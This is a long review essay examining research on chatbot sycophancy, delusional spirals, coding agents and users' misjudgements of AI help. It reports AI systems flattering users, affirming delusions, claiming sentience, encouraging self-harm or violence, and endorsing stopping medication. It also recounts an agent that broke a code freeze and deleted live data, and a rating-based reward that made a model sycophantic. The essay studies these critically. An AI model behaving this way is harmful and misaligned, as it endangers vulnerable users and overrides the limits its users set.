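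The experiment had no medical or personal questions, and a wrong travel plan had little consequence for participants. Some of the carry-over may also come from people staying close to the last number they gave. Still, the experiment provides the best evidence for any of the four mechanisms, because the researchers controlled how accurate the system was and watched what real people did. The results also fit earlier work. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people who see a model answer one question predict whether it will get others right, and found that these predictions can mislead them. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same sort, and people seem to apply similar rules of thumb to software, where they don't always hold.

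### From tasks to personal matters

Misplaced trust does little damage to someone who only asks a chatbot about spreadsheets, but in the cases that reached the press, the person went on to ask about other things. Psychiatric writing describes the same progression. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases of what it calls AI-associated psychosis begin with "innocuous everyday use" and then drift gradually. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes four phases, in which a user moves from harmless use to deeper and more personal topics, then becomes fixed in a belief and starts to shut out other people's views. These phases are based on reported cases, and nobody has followed a group of ordinary users to see how many pass through them.

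The largest count of people who drifted into relationships with chatbots comes from a forum where most of them were pleased about it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members who discuss their relationships with AI companions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the posts into categories such as how the relationship began and what good or harm the user reported.

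Only 16.7% of the posts, about 250, described how the relationship began. In 10.2% of all posts, the user hadn't been looking for a companion, including 6.6% in which they had started with productivity-focused use. (The paper's overview attributes the whole 10.2% to productivity, but its detailed breakdown doesn't.) In another 6.5%, the user had deliberately sought a companion. These make up about two in five of the posts that described an origin, so the overview's claim that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" looks too strong. But roughly the same number described starting with practical tasks, so this path is clearly not rare among people who become attached.

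One forum member wrote of working with "Mac" for months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry, without romance in mind. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding "please" and "thank you", then terms of endearment, and eventually named the chatbot. Neither had to switch products. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other systems came up in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, which people use specifically for companionship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out, however, that users of those services may gather in their own forums.

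People can be attached to a chatbot without being harmed by it. The model classified 25.4% of posts as describing a clear net benefit from the relationship and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. Emotional dependency appeared in 9.5%, confusion about reality in 4.6% and avoidance of real relationships in 4.3%. These figures measure perceived usefulness, since they rest on what users chose to write on a friendly forum. Someone who had a terrible time and left would probably not have a top-ranked post. Moderators also ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, which removes much of the material that would show a delusion developing.

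Members' stories of how their relationships with ChatGPT began may also be slightly too neat. Members often stress that they weren't lonely or looking for anything, and "it began as work" sounds more respectable than "I wanted a boyfriend". When the researchers had a second language model, GPT-5-nano, repeat the sorting, its results agreed only moderately with the first model's. Most importantly, nobody knows how many people used ChatGPT for creative projects in the same months and felt nothing for it.

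### How user and chatbot reinforce each other

Once the conversation turns to something the user can't check, the user and chatbot can begin to reinforce a false belief. The user suggests an idea, and the chatbot affirms it and adds detail. The user takes this as confirmation and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot builds on in turn. A long exchange of this kind is called a *delusional spiral*.

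An invented example shows how quickly a chatbot's praise can make someone overconfident. A man thinks there is a 1% chance that his theory is a real discovery. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to reply enthusiastically if the theory is right as if it is wrong, so each enthusiastic reply doubles his odds. After ten such replies, his odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and he is about 91% sure. If the chatbot would have praised the theory either way, the replies gave him no evidence and he should still be at 1%.

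A user doesn't have to be foolish or ill to fall into a delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot leads even an ideally rational user into one. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but it can't show how often it happens to people.

#### The logs of 19 people

The most detailed source on real conversations is a set of donated chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes logs from 19 people who, by their own or their relatives' account, were psychologically harmed by using a chatbot. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line, the support group that Allan Brooks works for. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

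The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 53 codes, or labels for things a message might do, then reduced them to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and talk of self-harm or violence. There were far too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. It scored how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, taking the three previous messages into account. A score of 7 was usually enough to apply a code, but the codes about harm and a few others needed a 9.

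The classifier found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It also found that the chatbots credited the user or the conversation with grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with at least one marker of sycophancy as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures overstate sycophancy and are less informative than the figure for grand significance, because one of the most common markers, at 36.3%, is a summary of what the user has just said. Summarising is an ordinary way to show understanding, and it wouldn't count as sycophancy under the stricter definition that Li and colleagues propose.

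The order of the messages gives some evidence of a feedback loop between user and chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was an estimated 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic messages may promote heavy use or result from it, but these data can't separate the two. One participant first used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

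The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. One of the 19 participants died by suicide. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence in response, 33.3% in one passage and 17% in another.

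These frequencies describe 19 selected people and shouldn't be read as rates for chatbot users. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why it appears in all 19. They had no comparison group of heavy users who were fine, so we can't tell whether 37.5% is unusual. The study also isn't fully independent of the press cases, because some participants had already featured in prominent news stories and the researchers thank Brooks, among others, for help in finding people. The labels are imperfect as well. The classifier's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample, and when two researchers checked every message flagged for violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133.

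#### Who influences whom

Even if all of this is true, the chatbot may only have echoed people who would have become deluded anyway. Television and radio have long featured in delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to test this idea in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using a nearly identical set of logs, also from 19 people.

They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and then modelled how earlier messages predict later ones. The model has four pathways: the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages. For a user's message, the model is

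log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

where *α* is the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the influence left over from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the influence left over from the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the relevant *z*, which then decays by a constant proportion with every turn. The *β*s set how strongly the leftover influence acts. The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence decays, the influence piles up.

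| Pathway | Strength (*β*) | Half-life, in turns of the affected party | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot, but only briefly. After three more replies, about 1% of its influence remains, compared with about 44% for a delusional message from the chatbot itself. The chatbot's influence on itself was also the largest on average. Without leftover influence from earlier messages, the modeled chance that a chatbot message endorses a delusion is typically about 7%. For roughly a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier output added at least 2 to the log-odds, enough to raise that chance from 7% to 36%.

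A user may introduce the idea, but the chatbot then keeps it going largely by staying consistent with what it has already written, which is a more specific explanation than flattery. If that is right, starting a new conversation, which is how Brooks got out, should help more than raising doubts again in the old one.

To test the sceptic's view, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, which then fitted the data much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this *Granger causality*, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. For example, a sleepless night could make the user more deluded and also lead to stranger replies from the chatbot.

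Errors in the labels are a further problem, however large the test statistic is. Human raters agreed with the classifier on only about two thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional. If the labels miss some of what a user already believes, the chatbot's replies may supply part of the missing information, and so seem to influence the user when they only reflect those beliefs. The classifier also saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's answer. The researchers acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free. Their results make mutual influence more plausible, but they don't rule out the sceptic's explanation.

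An experiment could settle whether chatbots cause delusions, but it would mean trying to make people delusional. Researchers can instead vary the chatbot's behaviour with simulated users. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 imitated the writing style of Reddit users in conversation with several chatbots, and delusional language increased less when the researchers gave the chatbot a score for how delusional the latest post was. This experiment tests how a change to the chatbot affects the language in a simulated conversation, but simulated users have no beliefs, so it can't show whether the same change would protect real people from delusions.

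### What changes in a long conversation

Language models adapt to the text they are given, an ability known as *in-context learning* that is a large part of what makes them useful. After an hour's work on a budget, a chatbot can follow the user's abbreviations and preferred layout without further instructions. It can pick up the vocabulary and assumptions of a delusion in the same way. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so it soon lost track of how a conversation had begun. Some later models can take in hundreds of times as much.

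In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same delusional conversation. One of the researchers had produced it by chatting with GPT-5 Instant as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 Instant took the name "Anima", claimed it was becoming conscious, and helped Lee log evidence for the simulation.

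Each model then received a set of worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication or cut off family. These came with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116. The models had no way to tell that they hadn't written the earlier replies. The researchers collected 200 replies in December 2025. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each reply scored 195 of them from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

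| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Change with more of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no conversation |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50; risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 |
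| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 by turn 50, then slipped to 2.47 |

GPT-4o, the model that plaintiffs blame in several lawsuits, showed the clearest change for the worse. It said it was not conscious when asked with no earlier conversation, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. When Lee proposed stopping his medication, it gave the standard warning to consult the prescriber. But it also agreed that the pills were dulling his view of the simulation, and offered to help him log what he noticed without them.

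Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. With no earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's messages as philosophy or metaphor. After fifty turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. It also apologised for earlier replies that another model had written. The same history that drew GPT-4o into the delusion gave these two models more evidence that something was wrong. An earlier version of GPT-5 had written the chatbot's half of that history, so developers can evidently change this behaviour, and long conversations don't inevitably lead to harm.

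However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. The conversation became more delusional as it went on, so the models given more of it were also given worse material. A 116-turn conversation about an ordinary topic might have had no such effect. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) comes closer to separating content from length by comparing matched conversations about growing distress with and without a delusional framing. With distress alone, every model failed in fewer than 6% of cases, and large differences between models appeared only when the delusion was present. Length may still matter by itself, since *DelusionEval* (2026) finds more delusional replies from chatbots with longer histories even after allowing for the chatbot's earlier replies.

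The results also call for caution because Nicholls and colleagues collected a single reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history, and based their main comparisons on 12 test messages. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and for using a script that adapted as it went along. It also criticises the study because the delusion was not about AI itself, but this seems unfair given what Anima said about itself. A more practical problem is that the researchers used a programming interface, while most people use an app or a website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two directly because, it argues, researchers almost never test the chat interfaces that people use.

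The study also measures only what chatbots write. It shows that some chatbots give riskier replies after such a conversation, but because Lee was a researcher and came to no harm, it doesn't show how those replies affect real users.

### Coding agents and the end of checking

An agent's good record can lead a user to drop safeguards that might have stopped it from deleting a database. Suppose that a programmer uses an agent that asks for approval before it runs each command. She reads and approves 200 commands without finding a problem. Because reading them takes time and has never caught anything, she lets the agent run commands without asking. Later she gives it the password to the live database, because copying results across by hand is tedious. Both decisions are understandable given the agent's record, but when it makes a bad mistake, nobody is checking its commands and the mistake can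 affect the real data.

A record of 200 commands without a failure is weaker evidence than it looks. With the same uniform prior as in the spreadsheet example, the chance that the next command fails is 1/202, or about 0.5%, but the chance that the next 200 all succeed is only 201/401, or about half. The record also doesn't show how much damage a failure could do, which the new password has just greatly increased.

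The evidence for this route is indirect. Biswas and colleagues found that people who believe a system is accurate accept more of its output, and they note that programmers make the same kind of choice when a code editor suggests a line. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, takes their result to suggest that early interactions have an outsized effect on what people later delegate. But accepting a suggested line is a much smaller step than giving an agent standing access to a company's data, so it is an extrapolation to claim that good results lead people to take the larger step. Some users may not need to see good results first. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the assistant from the earliest conversations, and a programmer with the same attitude might grant full access on the first day.

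Jason Lemkin's experience with Replit only partly fits this route. The agent could probably reach the live data from the start, and there is no sign that he gradually gave it more access or had stopped paying attention. But his code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to violate it.

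## How well can users judge whether an assistant helps them?

Lemkin found out almost at once that his agent had failed. People who use a chatbot to study, work or think about a quarrel usually get no such signal, and have to judge for themselves whether it is helping. Researchers can test that judgement by asking people what they think the assistant did for them, then comparing their measured results with those of people who worked without it or used a different version. In several such trials, people thought better of the assistant than the results justified, though in others they liked it and also benefited.

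### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest mismatch comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

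The researchers estimated

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24% beforehand, and after the study they put it at −20%. The measured value was +19%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes unaided took about 119 with AI, while the developers believed it had taken about 80.

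Participants' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. Outsiders also got this wrong. The 34 economists predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers reported the measured times themselves, so their combined records contradicted their own estimate. But the average developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so no one could have noticed a 19% difference just by looking at their own times.

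Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI lost time to prompting, waiting, checking the output and periods with no visible activity. These took up a larger share of their time than when they worked without AI, while writing code and looking things up took a smaller share. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and people who finish late but less tired may well remember the job as quick. Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear. If it's right, the assistant did help the developers by making the work easier, even though it didn't save them the time they thought it had.

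The trial's main weakness is its small size. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower. The setting was also hard for AI, since the participants were experts working on code they knew well, in projects averaging over a million lines. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

#### What newer tools changed

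The tools in that trial are now old. METR started a second one in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the returning developers' tasks by 18% and the new recruits' tasks by 4%. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower and from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out no effect at all. (*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged. That doesn't fit METR's own figures, in which the group went from 19% slower to 18% faster.)

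The true gain was probably larger, because some developers were so reluctant to work without AI that they declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this trial method is now unreliable. A speedup therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown.

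The 2025 slowdown may not apply to current coding tools, and there is little evidence on whether developers now judge their gains more accurately. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Estimates for the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build and doesn't matter much.

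An 18% cut in time makes someone only about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82), far short of three times. The survey covered different people doing different work, some of it with newer tools, so the gap doesn't measure error. But METR has its own reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. Its staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, although they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

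### Learning and medical decisions

A student can do well on practice questions with a chatbot's help and still learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook, a second had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had a tutoring version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without help.

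During practice, the students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and the students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only their books, and the tutor group scored about the same as that group. But the students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learnt less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without the tutor.

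This study is probably the best evidence in the field that users can like an assistant, do visibly better while using it and still end up worse off. But it covers only a few sessions at one school, and the exam came soon after the practice, so it can't show whether a student who used a chatbot all year would end the year behind. The students' mistake is understandable, because their good practice scores suggested that things were going well. But those scores reflected their work with the chatbot, and they took the exam without it.

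Medical questions pose a different problem, because users may get the answer wrong even when the chatbot can get it right on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the comparison group, any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

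The chatbots' medical knowledge didn't reach users because people left out symptoms that mattered and the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which users had to tell apart. The participants weren't ill, though, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The main results concern outcomes, so the trial is only indirect evidence about how well users judge the help they get. But it does show why a user's correct impression that a chatbot knows medicine can be a poor guide to whether it will help.

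### Advice about people's lives

Chatbots now give a lot of advice on matters where no exam or diagnosis can show whether it helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group chatted about things like hobbies. About 75% of those who got advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than the comparison group's.

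Three quarters is a high rate of following advice after a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot. The null result on well-being doesn't rule out other benefits, since someone who follows good advice about a CV may have a better career for it and feel much the same three weeks later. The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either conversation compares with none, or with asking a friend. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice and how they felt.

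Cheng and colleagues tested potentially harmful advice. People preferred the affirming chatbot in their live-chat experiment, but nobody outside each conflict knew who had been in the right. The version published in Science, which covers 2,405 participants in all, includes two further experiments that partly address this problem. Participants in these experiments imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in the role of a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

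Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read the affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants still rated the affirming replies as better, although those replies moved them away from Reddit's verdict, an outside but fallible judgement.

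People also had trouble recognising flattery. In their written comments on the live chat, participants described the affirming and the critical chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, according to Cheng and colleagues' earlier preprint. Scepticism about AI didn't protect them either. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told that a person had written it, but the reply influenced both groups about equally.

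The comparison lacked a neutral version of the chatbot, though. The researchers instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second judgement is harsh, and some of the difference in ratings and in willingness to apologise must come from that harshness, but no one can say how much. Cheng and colleagues did consider a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

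### What people's ratings respond to

If ratings don't follow outcomes closely, they may follow expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the US each read a page introducing a model and then work with one of six GPT or Claude models. A third read about the model they got, a third about a worse one, and a third about a better one, so that someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms, with a $10 bonus for the best entry in each task.

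Better models led to better work. How the model was described made no significant difference to the quality of the work, which GPT-5 scored, but it did affect people's opinions of the model. Those who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before they started, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Both groups' ratings became more accurate as they worked, but a smaller gap remained at the end.

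The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion. They used standardised coefficients, which here work like correlations, so 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
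| Increase in the user's confidence in doing the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs significantly from zero. On this evidence, two people who produced equally good work could form different opinions of the same model because one of them had expected more.

The data don't fully support the title. The middle row isn't very surprising, because people who say a model beat their expectations are nearly saying that their opinion of it went up. The first row is more interesting, but the quality score is noisy, and noise tends to hide real relationships. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, which was also how well the raters agreed with each other. With 162 people, each coefficient also has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so a weak link between quality and opinion could easily exist. Most people would also find it hard to say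 how good their acronym was, and they might do better at judging whether a spreadsheet adds up.

Still, the effect of the description on opinions is harder to dismiss, because the study assigned descriptions at random. Approval ratings for a deployed product may be biased in the same way, since nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT has already heard something about it.

### When the good opinion was deserved

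People's opinion of an assistant can also match the outcome. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults in the US and UK either to talk for about 20 minutes with a chatbot named overit or to complete surveys alone. Their breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average. Participants filled in a 16-question scale of breakup distress at the start and a week later.

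Among those who answered both times, distress fell from about 36 by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and by 3.7 in the comparison group. After a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3. The chatbot therefore seems to have sped up relief more than it changed how distressed people were after a month. Users rated their trust in it at 5.9 out of 7. Their willingness to recommend the app averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among people who had used it only to fill in surveys.

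The chatbot's design may explain some of this, because its main purpose wasn't to please users. It was instructed to find a belief that was keeping the user unhappy, such as "I'm not good enough", weigh the evidence for it and suggest other interpretations. Menzel and colleagues used a separate call to the model to check whether the conversation had done this, because they expected that a model told both to comfort and to challenge users would mostly comfort them. Some users found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, yet the ratings stayed high. This suggests that a less agreeable assistant can still be popular, even if people have some preference for flattery.

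The trial has weaknesses. A third of the participants dropped out before the one-week survey. The comparison group had no conversation, so the trial cannot rule out that writing about the breakup to anyone, or in a diary, would have worked as well. The chatbot group were also shown their answers as a "recovery score", which could have affected their later answers. Participants reported their own distress, and people who have enjoyed using an app may feel inclined to report progress even when the questions are not about the app.

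Workplace trials avoid that problem by counting what people produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company randomly gave some of their developers access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, though with a wide margin of error, so developers at these companies who felt more productive with it may have been right.

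Becker and colleagues object that such measures can rise without more work getting done. Developers may split a job into smaller pieces when an assistant makes each piece easy, or write longer code that does the same thing. This concern is fair, and it's why they fixed the list of tasks before deciding who could use AI. But their trial covered 16 experts working on familiar code, while the company experiments covered thousands of people doing ordinary jobs, so both results can be right for the people studied.

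### A missing benefit is not yet a harm

An assistant that makes no difference to someone has failed to help them but hasn't harmed them. The last column of the table gives a judgement on each trial.

| Trial | What users thought or did | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 16 developers | AI cut their time by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer | Modest harm: lost time |
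| METR's follow-up, 57 developers | Many did not want to work without AI | Tasks took 18% less time (returning) and 4% less (new); neither clearly differs from zero | Probably a benefit of unknown size |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Did not think they had learnt less | Exam scores 17% lower | Harm to learning |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Thought they had done better in the exam | Exam scores about the same | Missing benefit in the exam |
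| Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public | Main results cover outcomes only | Decisions no better than with other sources | Missing benefit |
| Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 adults | About 75% said they followed the advice | Well-being no better than after a chat about hobbies | Missing benefit |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat, 800 people | Rated affirming replies 9% higher | 10% less willing to repair the relationship | Possible harm |
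| Morabito and colleagues, 162 people | Opinions moved with expectations | No clear link between opinions and quality of work | Not a test of benefit |
| Menzel and colleagues, 254 adults | Liked and trusted the chatbot | Distress fell by 9.2 points, compared with 3.7 | Benefit |
| Cui and colleagues, 4,867 developers | Main result covers output only | 26% more completed tasks | Benefit, if the tasks are comparable |

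Only two rows show users doing worse than a group without AI. The developers took some minutes longer per task and the students scored lower on an exam, neither of which was catastrophic. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, so their experiments can't show that people would have been better off asking neither.

A chatbot that doesn't help can still harm people if they believe it does and give up something better to use it. Suppose a man with a worrying symptom asks a chatbot instead of phoning a nurse, and feels reassured. If the chatbot does no better than a search engine, and the nurse would have sent him to hospital, he is worse off for having used it. Trials that compare a chatbot with "any source you like" partly capture this harm, but trials that compare it with nothing don't. This is one reason to be careful with the breakup result, since someone who would otherwise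 have called a close friend might have been worse off talking to the chatbot.

### When judgement is likely to fail

Users can't directly observe whether an assistant helped them, because they see what happened with it but not what would have happened without it. In the breakup trial, distress fell for 84.8% of the people who used the chatbot and answered a week later, and each of them could reasonably have credited it. But distress also fell for 68.5% of the people who had only filled in surveys. If the chatbot stopped nobody from recovering, about four in five of the users who improved would have improved without it.

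People could run their own comparison by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use the assistant, but they would need many tasks. If the times a developer takes for similar tasks typically vary by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, she would need nearly 200 tasks with AI, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% difference. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce can't run this comparison because they can't repeat the divorce with and without the assistant.

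Users find it harder to judge whether an assistant helps them when its effects are delayed, particularly if an early sign of success is misleading. The Turkish students saw their practice scores rise before the exam showed what they had learnt. In software, the later problems may also fall to somebody else. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites usage data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which show individual gains persisting into May 2026 while review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. These data don't come from a randomised comparison, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. If it did, a developer could be right that she is writing more code without knowing that a colleague is spending more time reviewing it.

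Fluent answers remove another warning sign. People who give bad advice often hesitate or contradict themselves, but a chatbot can write as well about a condition the user doesn't have as about one the user does. Experiments by Jones and colleagues support the idea that people need another way to detect bad advice. Their consistently wrong model was much less persuasive when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. This is the only experiment here that deliberately varied the feedback. The roles of delay and missing comparisons are inferred from trials that differ in many other ways.

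If this is right, people should judge an assistant best on tasks they do often, where the result comes quickly and they know how long the work takes by hand. But METR's first group of developers had most of these advantages. They could run their code to see whether it worked, had done such tasks for years, and kept a record of their hours. They could judge whether code was correct well enough to reject most of the AI's suggestions, but they couldn't see from this feedback how long the same task would have taken without AI.

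## Why did ratings and product tests miss the harm?

Unlike a single user, a company that runs a chatbot can give a new version to randomly chosen users, leave everyone else on the old one and compare the two groups. Companies call this an *A/B test*. OpenAI ran one in April 2025 on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it, but withdrew it a few days later for being too sycophantic.

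### The training change

OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them. The April update included changes to how the model used memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on *approval ratings*, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

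An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal based on ratings scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply totals 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The frank reply has the higher total as long as *w* is below 0.4. At *w* = 0.5, the flattering reply totals 0.75 and the frank one 0.70, so training makes flattery more likely even though the primary signal scores frankness higher.

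OpenAI's posts about the update don't include the real weights, but they do describe the outcome. Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

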